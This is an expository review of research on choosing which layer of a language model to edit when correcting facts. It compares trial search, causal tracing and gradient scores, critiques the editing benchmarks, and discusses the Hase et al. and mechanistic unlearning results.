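An editor who doesn't know what caused an error can still try the same edit at many layers, measure the results and keep the layer that scores best. Some researchers prefer this even when a theory is available. They argue that an edit can work at many layers, and that testing identifies the best one for a particular model more reliably than a theory of where facts are stored. Researchers with other views already rely on such tests. Meng and colleagues used them for their fine-tuning baselines, and Santurkar and colleagues used them for each method they compared.

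### One layer for every fact

Datta and colleagues edited single facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, testing every feed-forward layer one at a time. They used R-ROME, a version of ROME that uses averaged keys throughout its formula. For each benchmark, they looked for the "golden layer", the one with the highest average success. They also recorded the layer where the edit succeeded best for each fact.

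The table compares the two in percent. ZsRE consists of short factual questions, WikiBio of long statements from biographies, and WikiRecent of recent facts.

| Benchmark | GPT-2 XL: best layer per fact | GPT-2 XL: best fixed layer | LLaMA2: per fact | LLaMA2: fixed | Gemma3: per fact | Gemma3: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 100.00 | 99.93 | 96.91 | 96.67 | 99.97 | 97.63 |
| WikiBio | 88.97 | 82.56 | 100.00 | 99.12 | 92.96 | 85.38 |
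| WikiRecent | 99.74 | 98.87 | 98.97 | 97.92 | 99.91 | 97.89 |
| CounterFact | 100.00 | 98.71 | 100.00 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Datta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in five of 15 comparisons, which include a fifth benchmark. The size of the gap is more informative than its significance, because the best layer for a fact cannot do worse on that fact than a fixed layer. In this table, the gap is below 2.5 percentage points except on WikiBio, where it reaches 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma3.

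Even those two gaps probably overstate what a better choice of layer could gain. The per-fact figure is an upper bound, since the researchers picked each layer after seeing its result. Suppose an edit has a 90% chance of success at each of three layers, independently of the others. Any fixed layer then succeeds on 90% of facts, but at least one of the three succeeds on 99.9%. The gap of almost ten points is due to chance, and no rule that picks a layer in advance could close it. With 48 layers to pick from, chance could inflate the per-fact figure even more.

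Someone correcting a single error doesn't have to choose a layer in advance. They can edit each layer in turn, restore the weights each time, and compare the results. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, which introduces the editor MOSE, reports that a ROME edit takes about 12 seconds on average on one graphics processor. At that rate, trying 32 layers takes about six and a half minutes, plus the time to estimate ROME's matrix C for each layer. Judging the results is harder, because edits at many layers will correct the prediction. Comparing their generalization and locality requires rewordings of the original question and unrelated questions. Some of these should be kept for a final check, because the chosen layer's score on the questions used to choose it will usually be too high.

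A fixed layer saves this work if a small sample is enough to find it. Datta and colleagues chose a layer using about a tenth of each benchmark, roughly 100 facts for ZsRE and 30 for WikiBio, and tested it on the rest. In GPT-2 XL, they chose layer 15 from the ZsRE sample. Success on the remaining facts was 99.62% at that layer, compared with 99.93% at the best layer, 19. The largest loss was in Gemma3, where they chose layer 27 from the ZsRE sample and success was 93.28%, compared with 97.63% at the best layer, 18.

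They also chose a layer on one benchmark and used it on another, which changed success by only 1.8 points on average. They conclude that the best layers depend on the model and hardly on the data. But some drops were much larger than the average. On WikiBio, Gemma3 reached about 85% at the layer chosen with WikiBio facts, but only 70.5% at the layer chosen with ZsRE and 68.1% at the one chosen with CounterFact. Long biographical statements may behave differently from short answers, so the sample should resemble the errors that the editor wants to correct.

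### A different winner for each measure

The golden layers above scored highest on success. Datta and colleagues also found the best layer for each of their other measures, and these layers are often far apart. "Linked facts" is their portability score, which on these two benchmarks is based on questions one step of reasoning away from the edited fact. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last layer is 47 in GPT-2 XL and 31 in LLaMA2.

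| Model and benchmark | Success | Generalization | Locality | Linked facts | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 19 | 17 | 47 | 29 | 16 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 18 | 18 | 47 | 15 | 16 |
| LLaMA2, ZsRE | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| LLaMA2, CounterFact | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma3, ZsRE | 18 | 40 | 11 | 22 | 19 |
| Gemma3, CounterFact | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Some of these differences matter little, because neighbouring layers often score almost the same. For LLaMA2 on CounterFact, the success rate was 99.95% at layer 4 and 99.69% at layer 2.

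In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer gives the best locality on all five benchmarks, with scores above 99.5%, probably because an edit there does almost nothing. R-ROME changes the layer's output at the subject's last token, and no attention block remains above the last layer to carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. An edit that changes no predictions has perfect locality, so choosing a layer by locality alone would favor failed edits, and the same caution applies to any other single measure.

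Sometimes the measures conflict seriously. On ZsRE, causal tracing and the gradient score described below led Datta and colleagues to different layers in Gemma3. Editing the layer chosen by tracing gave 85.8% success and 94.2% locality, while editing the layer chosen by the gradient score gave 95.4% success and 77.4% locality. Which layer is better depends on whether the editor cares more about correcting the error or avoiding side effects. Datta and colleagues combine the measures by rescaling each to the range it covers and taking the average. This gives every measure the same weight, which is a judgment about what matters that can't be derived from the trial itself.

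### A gradient score in place of the search

For large samples, trying every layer becomes slow. Datta and colleagues therefore propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), a score that requires no edits and took between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the time of a full search in GPT-2 XL. For each sample question, let g be the gradient of the loss on the model's old answer with respect to the weights of layer L, and let g′ be the gradient of the loss on the new answer. Both come from the unedited model. The score is

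score(L) = Σ g·g′

where the sum runs over the sample questions. LGA drops layers whose gradient scores are outliers and selects the highest-scoring layer among the rest.

The length of g measures how strongly the old answer depends on the layer's weights. Datta and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning the weights with large gradients can make a model forget memorized text, so they consider such a layer a good place to remove the old answer. The length of g′ measures how easily changes to the layer can teach the model the new answer. Lee and colleagues used the same idea to set learning rates. The product g·g′ is large only if both gradients are long and point in similar directions. Summing this product over questions favours layers that matter for many facts.

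The formal argument starts from the earlier result that the smallest change Δ that lowers the loss on the new answer by δ has a length of about δ/|g′|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·g′ is at most |g||g′|. Let G be the length of the longest old-answer gradient at any layer. For a layer where g·g′ is positive, |g′| is then at least g·g′/G, so

|Δ| ≤ δG / (g·g′)

A higher score thus guarantees a lower ceiling on the size of the change.

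This bound is correct, but it is a weak reason to use the score. If the aim is a small change, the editor can compute |g′| and select the layer where it is largest. Suppose layer A has g = (1, 0) and g′ = (3, 4), and layer B has g = g′ = (2, 0). Layer A scores 3 and layer B scores 4, so LGA selects B. But lowering the loss by 1 takes a change of length 1/5 in layer A and 1/2 in layer B. The upper bound for layer A is 2/3, far more than the 1/5 it needs.

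The direction of the gradients is also a problem for the idea that LGA finds layers suited to removing the old answer. The smallest change is Δ = −δg′/|g′|². To a first approximation, it alters the loss on the old answer by

g·Δ = −δ(g·g′)/|g′|²

If the score is positive, this number is negative, so the edit makes the old answer more probable as well. The gradients probably align because both answers follow the same question and are often of the same kind, such as two cities. A layer with a high score may well influence this kind of answer, but the theory doesn't establish that it is the best layer to edit.

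The experiments moderately support LGA. The table shows percentage success with R-ROME. "Random" is the average over three randomly chosen layers, and "trial" is the layer that scored best on the sample of facts.

| Model and benchmark | Random | Causal tracing | SaLEM | LGA | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 85.39 | 96.65 | 69.10 | 98.51 | 99.62 |
| LLaMA2, ZsRE | 95.76 | 95.87 | – | 96.25 | 96.50 |
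| Gemma3, ZsRE | 81.97 | 85.81 | – | 95.35 | 93.28 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | – | 68.94 | 40.61 | 74.84 | 82.56 |
| LLaMA2, WikiBio | – | 88.18 | 83.96 | 95.60 | 98.35 |
| Gemma3, WikiBio | – | 68.17 | 81.53 | 81.24 | 85.38 |

LGA did better than causal tracing in all six cases, but trial edits did better than LGA in five. For LLaMA2 on ZsRE, three random layers were almost as good as any method's choice, so searching for a layer brought little benefit. Three layers are a small sample for a baseline, but the contrast with Gemma3 is large enough to suggest that some models are much more sensitive to the choice of layer than others.

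Mishra, Soliman and colleagues (2024) proposed SaLEM, the other gradient method in the table, in *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers*. They object that choosing a layer by hand requires prior knowledge and that causal tracing requires a lot of computation. SaLEM instead computes how salient each layer is for the undesired output. Mishra, Soliman and colleagues (2025) explain in the patent *Systems and methods for updating large language models* that the saliency value comes from the mean of the layer's gradient values, and that a small auxiliary network then computes new weights for the layer with the highest value. In their own tests, SaLEM matched the accuracy of earlier methods with a third of the edits. Its poor results in GPT-2 XL may be partly because Datta and colleagues used R-ROME instead of the auxiliary network to edit the layer it chose. However, on WikiRecent,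 SaLEM chose a slightly better layer of GPT-2 XL than LGA did.

Datta and colleagues attribute LGA's advantage to its use of both gradients. To test this, they ranked layers by |g′| alone on WikiBio. In LLaMA2 and Gemma3, this gave exactly the same results as LGA's full score. In GPT-2 XL, LGA averaged 0.73 over all measures, and |g′| alone averaged 0.49. An improvement in one model out of three is too little evidence to say that the old answer's gradient helps in general.

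Causal tracing has had better results in models that process speech. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) concludes that edits to these models work better at places with larger tracing effects. Part of the evidence compares words rather than layers, because for spoken facts tracing selected the same late encoder layers, 27 to 29, for both the first and the last word of the subject. Edits tied to the first word scored higher. For text, tracing selected different layers for the two words, and edits based on the last word, at layers 8, 10 and 12, worked better.

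### A new choice for each fact

Other methods choose a layer separately for each edit, to try to get closer to the best layer for that fact. *Interpretability-based Tailored Knowledge Editing in Transformers* (2024) adjusts the depth of the edit to how the model processes each fact, on the grounds that models recall different attributes at different layers.

MOSE makes this choice with a formula. Like ROME and MEMIT, it computes a key for the new fact and the output that the layer should return for it. It then compares the layers by

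missing output / (size of the layer's weights × strength of its activation)

The missing output is the difference between what the layer should return and what it returns now. Activation strength measures how much the layer's hidden units respond to the input. MOSE selects the layer with the lowest value, which is one that responds strongly to the fact and needs little correction for its size. It then edits that layer and the two next to it.

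An ablation study compared three versions of MOSE in LLaMA3-8B on CounterFact. Editing the fixed layer that ROME uses worked worst, editing the selected layer worked better, and editing the selected layer with its neighbours worked best. The paper concludes that knowledge is distributed across layers, so no fixed layer suits all of it.

The ablation involved many facts inserted in successive batches, which allows a simpler explanation of its result. When every edit goes to one fixed layer, each new edit can damage earlier ones. If the formula sends different batches to different layers, each layer receives fewer edits and suffers less damage, even if the formula's choices don't reflect where a fact belongs. Editing the neighbouring layers as well spreads the changes further. Testing a version that picks a random layer for each batch would separate the two explanations. A single correction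 has no accumulated edits to spread across layers, so the ablation is only weak evidence that the formula would help in that case.

### Training 1,000 facts at 160 locations

The best layer to edit with R-ROME may not be the best for other editing methods. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search using ordinary fine-tuning. They tested 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B, five in each of its 32 layers: the whole layer, the attention block, the feed-forward layer, and each of the feed-forward layer's two main matrices separately. They searched Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in the same way.

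At each location, they trained the model on 1,000 ZsRE facts together, so the results describe a large batch of corrections rather than a single one. They measured success and generalization, but instead of locality they measured how well the model kept its general abilities, using mathematical word problems, multiple-choice questions and translation. These tests can reveal broad damage to the model, but not whether its answer about a neighbouring subject has changed.

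Each measure favours different layers:

- Success was close to 100% almost everywhere, so it hardly distinguishes between layers.
- Generalization was highest in the early layers, around layers 3 to 8. It fell in the middle of the network, rose to a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and fell again.
- General ability also had an early and a late peak, but the model kept it best when the training changed a later layer.

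Editing an early layer is better for generalization, while editing a late one is better for preserving the model's general ability. Yang, Tang and colleagues prioritized general ability, partly because training on several wordings of each fact can improve generalization afterwards. They chose one feed-forward matrix in layer 22 for LLaMA3-8B, all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and one feed-forward matrix in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Late layers also gave strong results in Qwen2.5-7B, though not the best.

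Edits succeed almost every time at so many locations that it seems unlikely only a few layers can hold a new fact. The original facts may still have been stored in a particular place, since training can write new information into weights that never held the old.

The training procedure mattered more for success than the location. Earlier editing studies had fine-tuned on each fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead made several passes over the whole set. With the location unchanged, one fine-tuning method's success on 1,000 ZsRE facts rose from 75.3% to 99.7% in LLaMA3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral-7B. Under the old procedure, later facts had overwritten earlier ones, so a layer tested that way could have seemed unsuitable when the training was at fault. The two procedures are the same when there is only one fact to correct, so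 this improvement doesn't carry over to that case.

### Questions that combine two facts

A correction should also reach questions that combine the new fact with another one, such as who the new president's spouse is. The depth of the edit could matter for these questions because the model may first have to identify the president and then look up that person's spouse in later layers. An edit near the output leaves few layers for the second step, which simple questions don't require.

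Early edits have the opposite weakness. They could work when the edited fact comes first in a chain of reasoning but fail when it comes second. Suppose an editor uses ROME to change a model's answer for who is mayor of Seattle, and a user asks for the mayor of the city with the Space Needle. The edited layer returns the new value when it receives the key for "Seattle", but the question doesn't contain that word. If the model identifies the city as Seattle only in layers above the edit, the edited layer never receives the key, and the model is likely to name the old mayor.

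The portability scores of Datta and colleagues, which measure whether an edit carries over to linked facts, don't consistently favor early or late layers. The best layer for portability was later than the best layer for success in all three models on ZsRE, but earlier in all three on CounterFact. Even at the best layers, portability was only 44% to 60%, while success at its best layers was above 96%. In GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, portability was 48.4% at the best layer and averaged 47.8% across three random layers, so choosing the best layer added only 0.6 percentage points.

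These percentages are hard to interpret because the tables don't include scores for the unedited models. In Gemma3 on CounterFact, editing layer 0 gave the best scores for both linked facts and locality, as one would expect if edits there changed little and the model got some of the answer tokens right anyway. A better test would separate questions by whether the edited fact comes first or second and compare the same edits at several depths.

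### Inflated success scores

A trial is only as reliable as its scores, and the usual scores greatly overstate how often edits succeed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and selected those that a model had answered incorrectly. They corrected each answer separately, starting from the original weights each time, and then asked the edited model the question under realistic conditions. Averaged across six editing methods, LLaMA2-7B gave the right answer in 38.5% of cases after editing. Under the usual scoring, the success rate is around 96%.

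The usual procedure helps the edited model in four ways. It uses the question exactly as it appeared in the edit and cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Like Datta and colleagues' scoring, it also supplies the correct beginning of the answer at each step (teacher forcing) and gives partial credit for matching tokens.

Yang, Sun and colleagues removed these aids when testing LLaMA3-8B on 3,000 of their questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are success rates in percent.

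| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| The model continues from its own output | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The output ends at a natural stopping point | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

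The last change causes the largest drop for fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT. The edited models often give the right answer but then repeat it or add false statements. For example, one correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

GRACE has the most extreme results. It leaves the original weights alone and replaces a hidden state at one layer with an entry from a codebook. Its success falls from 99.8% to zero, and adding instructions before the question is enough to cause more than half of that drop. For such a method, ranking layers or blocks by the usual scoring would reflect differences that have no practical value.

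The same caution applies to the success figures of Datta and colleagues, especially for long answers. With edits at the best fixed layer for WikiBio, GPT-2 XL predicted 82.56% of the tokens correctly. If errors were independent, it would get a whole ten-token answer right only about 15% of the time. Editing a layer that scores well by token may therefore rarely produce a fully correct answer.

Realistic testing might also change which layers are golden, since it may not lower every layer's score equally. Pan and colleagues found that allowing edits in the last three layers of LLaMA-2 made the output much more repetitive, a fault that the usual scoring misses because it cuts off the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues compared methods, not layers, so their results don't show whether the ranking would change. Yang, Tang and colleagues let the model continue from its own output in their fine-tuning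 experiments, which makes their near-perfect success figures more credible.

### Repeating the search

Critics can object that trial and error explains nothing and must be repeated for each model. The results above support the second objection. On ZsRE, the best layer for edit success was 19 in GPT-2 XL, 10 in LLaMA2 and 18 in Gemma3, and fine-tuning led to layer 22 in one model and layer 6 in another. Changing the editing method can also require a new search, since ROME and fine-tuning worked best at very different layers of GPT-2 XL.

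An editor may be able to reuse a layer choice from another model in the same family. Yang, Tang and colleagues had chosen layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, the seventh of its 28 layers. A full search in the 72-billion-weight version would have taken too much computation, so they tried two shortcuts, again with 1,000 facts trained together. The first used the same layer number, and the second used the same relative depth, which is the twentieth of the larger model's 80 layers (80 × 7/28 = 20). Success was around 99% with both, and generalization was 65.3% with the first and about 68% with the second. The small difference suggests that an approximate location is good enough, though without a full search nobody knows how much better another layer would have been.

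The lack of an explanation is a more serious weakness, because a trial can detect only the side effects its test covers. For example, a search based on CounterFact would have missed ROME's effect on other facts about the same subject, which is predictable from ROME's formula. Someone who understands how the edit works therefore knows which questions to add to the test.

A plausible explanation of how a model recalls facts doesn't guarantee a good choice of layer. Causal tracing is based on such an explanation, but using it to choose the layer gave 68% success on WikiBio in Gemma3, while choosing by trial edits on about 30 facts gave 85%.

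## Whether the place of storage predicts the best layer to edit

Editors who use causal tracing to choose a layer rely on a short argument:

1. Causal tracing finds the layers where a model stores a fact.
2. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.
3. Therefore, causal tracing shows which layer to edit.

Meng and colleagues supported the claim that the place of storage predicts the best layer to edit by showing that, on average, ROME worked best at about the depth where the tracing effect peaked. But averages can match even if the claim fails for most individual facts, and someone correcting one prediction needs it to hold for that prediction. Hase and colleagues therefore tested it on individual facts.

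### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly, so that each case had something to locate. To trace a fact, they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token. ROME and MEMIT normally edit layers 4 to 9 of this model (numbered from 1, as in this study), but the effect peaked outside that range for many facts, including some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

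The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

Edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer, with a correlation of −0.13. They would have worked better if tracing were a good guide. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression over all the layers gave the following R² values, where R² is the share of the variation in rewrite scores that a predictor explains.

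| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Choice of edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once we know which layer ROME edited, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation in edit success. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing doesn't help choose which layer to edit. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with ZsRE questions, and with a localization method that sets internal vectors to zero instead of restoring them.

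Facts might be spread so widely that an edit at almost any layer would change part of them. For 74 facts, however, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. Even for these, adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing restores the right answer after noise has corrupted the subject, while the usual edit inserts a wrong answer for a subject without noise. Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing problem to test whether this difference explained their result. For one of their prompts, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the right answer is "Spain" and the usual edit inserts "Sweden".

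- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer that it gave when noise corrupted the subject.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact forcing raises the probability of "Spain" while noise corrupts the subject, which is the closest match to tracing.

They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with fine-tuning that capped each weight change and edited either one layer or five adjacent layers. The five-layer edits could change exactly the layers that tracing had restored. In the table, the first number is the percentage of variation in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explains, and the second is how many percentage points the tracing effect adds.

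| Problem | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual edit | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

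The tracing effect adds at most 3.2 points. It adds the most for fact forcing, as expected, but hardly anyone needs to make a model answer correctly about a subject hidden by noise. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces. Tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasure, which is perhaps the most damaging result for the argument, because knowing where a model stores a fact should help most when removing it.

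### The ceiling on ROME's success

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had very little variation to predict. The correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 was computed mostly from successful edits. Hase and colleagues tuned the editing methods to keep average scores from exceeding 99%, but scores near that limit still leave little variation.

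The same ceiling makes the choice of layer look more important than it is. Hase and colleagues report that the regression on the tracing effect had a typical error of 0.315, which implies a total variance of about 0.10 in the rewrite scores. If the averages at eight of the nine layers all lie between 0.96 and 1, differences among them can contribute at most 0.0004 to this variance. Nearly all of the R² of 0.947 must therefore come from the gap between those eight layers and the last one, where the average score must have been close to zero. As with R-ROME, an edit to the last layer can't reach the end of the prompt. The high R² is therefore a good reason not to use ROME on the last layer, but it doesn't show that the choice among the other eight matters for success.

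The other editing methods provide a fairer test because the choice of layer left more of the variation unexplained: 24% with fine-tuning of one layer and 32% with MEMIT, compared with 5% with ROME. The tracing effect explained almost none of the remainder for fine-tuning or MEMIT, so the negative result doesn't depend on ROME's ceiling.

If only edit success matters, the near-maximum success rates still support Hase and colleagues' conclusion, because tracing can't improve much on a method that works at almost every layer. But tracing could help with generalization or locality.

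### Generalization and locality

Hase and colleagues repeated the regressions for rewordings of the prompt and for neighbouring subjects. The table gives the results for the usual edit, in the same format as above.

| Method | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 27.9 + 2.4 | 1.1 + 0.5 |
| MEMIT | 24.6 + 2.3 | 0.4 + 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 6.1 + 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 3.6 + 0.1 | 1.4 + 0.1 |

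These scores vary much more within each layer, but tracing still explains very little of the variation. Across all the altered problems, it adds at most 2.7 points of R² for generalization and 2.0 for locality. R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so even these small gains need not mean that edits work better where the tracing effect is larger. When the researchers averaged success, generalization and locality, they found that at most layers ROME tended to do slightly worse when the tracing effect was larger.

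The choice of layer explains about 1% of the variation in locality, so the claim that it matters far more than the tracing effect does not hold for that measure. Most of the rest probably comes from the facts themselves, since some subjects have closer neighbours than others.

For a fourth measure, the researchers had the unedited model describe each subject, then measured how much less probable those descriptions were under the edited model. Later layers were generally better to edit by this measure, which is mostly the opposite of the trend for the other measures. Pan and colleagues similarly found that edits to higher layers of LLaMA-2 preserved more of a subject's other properties. If different measures favour different layers, a single tracing peak cannot predict the best layer for all of them.

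Another limitation of the regressions is that they compare different facts at the same layer, whereas someone correcting a prediction has to compare different layers for the same fact.

| Fact | Tracing effect at layer 5 | Tracing effect at layer 13 | Generalization at layer 5 | Generalization at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Tracing identifies the better layer for both facts. But at each layer, fact B has a larger tracing effect than fact A and generalizes worse, so the correlation within each layer is negative. This happens because B is harder to edit at every layer. A regression with a separate baseline for each fact would control for this difference, but Hase and colleagues did not include one.

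This gap in the analysis probably matters little for edit success. Datta and colleagues found that the best layer for each fact usually did little better than a fixed one, so even a perfect method of choosing the layer would help little. For generalization, the gap means that tracing could be more useful than the regressions suggest.

### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues accept the first premise but reject the second. They think tracing is a reasonable way to find where a model stores factual information, but they suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. An edit at one layer could then override what five or ten others add to the running sum. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that where information enters the sum matters. They leave the explanation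 to later work.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a mechanism that could explain why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. A feed-forward layer has many more hidden units than outputs. In a small GPT-2 model, its second matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in the hidden vector have no effect on the output. The hidden vector can still differ between subjects along these directions, because the layer receives information about the subject from earlier parts of the network. A rank-one edit can connect this unused difference to an output that the layer could already produce but normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

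An edit can work in a layer that previously held no information about the fact being edited. Suppose a layer has two hidden units and one output, and its second matrix gives the units weights of 0 and 1. "Space Needle" turns on only the first unit, so the layer returns 0 and contributes nothing to the answer about where the Space Needle is. If an editor changes the first weight from 0 to 2, the layer returns 2 for the Space Needle.

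To test this on real edits, Makelov and colleagues took ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and built a substitute for each one that leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden vector along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the substitute closely resembled the ROME edit. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the original second matrix's output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. The substitutes therefore relied almost entirely on differences that the unedited layer did not use.

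This helps explain why ROME succeeds at so many layers. It explains less about the quality of the edits, because Makelov and colleagues compared the two interventions only by rewrite score and by how they change the layer's output. Their results don't establish whether edits through a dormant pathway generalize worse than edits to a layer the model already uses for the fact.

### What tracing still predicts in newer models

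Even if tracing can't identify the best layer to edit, it may help with other choices. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, and to the role of feed-forward layers at that token. They add that testing the token position fact by fact would give stronger evidence.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, checked both the position and the layer, comparing two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two conventional models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. All four have seven or eight billion weights. Masked diffusion models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Every position can attend to every other, so the subject's last token can receive information from the words after it, which might have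 changed where the model recalls a fact. Park and Jo used MEMIT to insert 500 facts at once, so their results are for batches of edits rather than single corrections.

In all four models, tracing pointed to early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and edits at that token worked best. The pattern was similar in three further diffusion models. In DiffuLLaMA, for example, edits succeeded 96% of the time at the subject's last token, 65% at its first, and 33% just after the subject. But tracing can also identify the wrong position. In DiffuGPT, the tracing effect peaked at the subject's first token, where 62% of edits succeeded, compared with 91% at the last.

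Park and Jo edited four layers at a time, at different depths in each diffusion model, and compared the success of each edit with the average tracing effect in the same layers. In LLaDA, the rank correlation was 0.98, so ranking the layers by either measure gave almost the same order. In Dream, it was 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers, where the tracing effect had already fallen.

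Inaccurate tracing is unlikely to explain why edits also worked outside the layers involved in recall. The researchers also located facts in Dream with a gradient-based method and by setting feed-forward outputs to zero, and both methods largely agreed with tracing on those layers, each with a rank correlation of 0.98. Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trial. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it describes averages over many facts.

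Agreement among localization methods is limited support for the first premise. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from language models, points out that checking one localization method against another is circular, since the two can agree and both be wrong. The testbed avoids the problem by fixing which weights will store the information before the model learns it. No comparable record exists of where GPT-J or Dream stores its facts.

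Later work has also changed some of the standard layer choices. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) cites Hase and colleagues' result as its reason for testing single edits at every layer of Llama-3-8B. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, did best on many measures. The same was true in Llama-2, for which Yao and colleagues had suggested layer 5. Park and Jo similarly found that layers 1 to 4 were best in LLaMA-3. But Datta and colleagues, who used a slightly different editor and other scores, found the highest success in LLaMA2 at later layers.

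*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) adapts MEMIT to common-sense statements with a subject, a verb and an object, and edits the layers where a moving average of the tracing effect is highest. These layers always differed from MEMIT's standard ones, and the adapted method consistently did better. Choosing layers by tracing may have helped, but some or all of the improvement may come from editing at a different token. Standard MEMIT edited only at the subject, while the adapted method could also edit at the verb or the object, and the comparison used whichever of the three did best on validation data.

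### Locating the mechanism instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept that tracing is a poor guide but argue that another kind of localization works better. Tracing measures how much each part of the network affects the final answer, so it can favour layers that only read out a fact and put it into the required form. If an edit changes only this "attribute extraction", the original fact remains in the model, and a question in another format may still retrieve it. They therefore look for the earlier "fact lookup" layers, which add information about the subject to the vector that represents it.

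Their first dataset lists 1,567 athletes and their sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer. In Gemma-7B, the probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7, so the researchers selected the feed-forward layers in that range. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose between layers 2 and 8.

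CounterFact has too many different answers for this method. For that dataset, the researchers first identified the parts of the model that directly raise the score of the right answer, then searched for the feed-forward layers that supply those parts with information. They fine-tuned only the selected layers on the new answers, along with other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. The versions based on tracing could change the same number of weights.

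All the localization methods did about equally well on prompts in the original format, but they differed on harder tests. When the researchers edited the model to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes and then asked multiple-choice questions, training the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than training any other choice of weights. They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers returned after edits based on tracing, compared with only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

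The next table comes from a related experiment, in which the researchers tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. It shows how often, in percent, the models still gave the old answer, so lower is better. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Weights trained | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
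| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Fact lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| All feed-forward layers in the comparison | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 |

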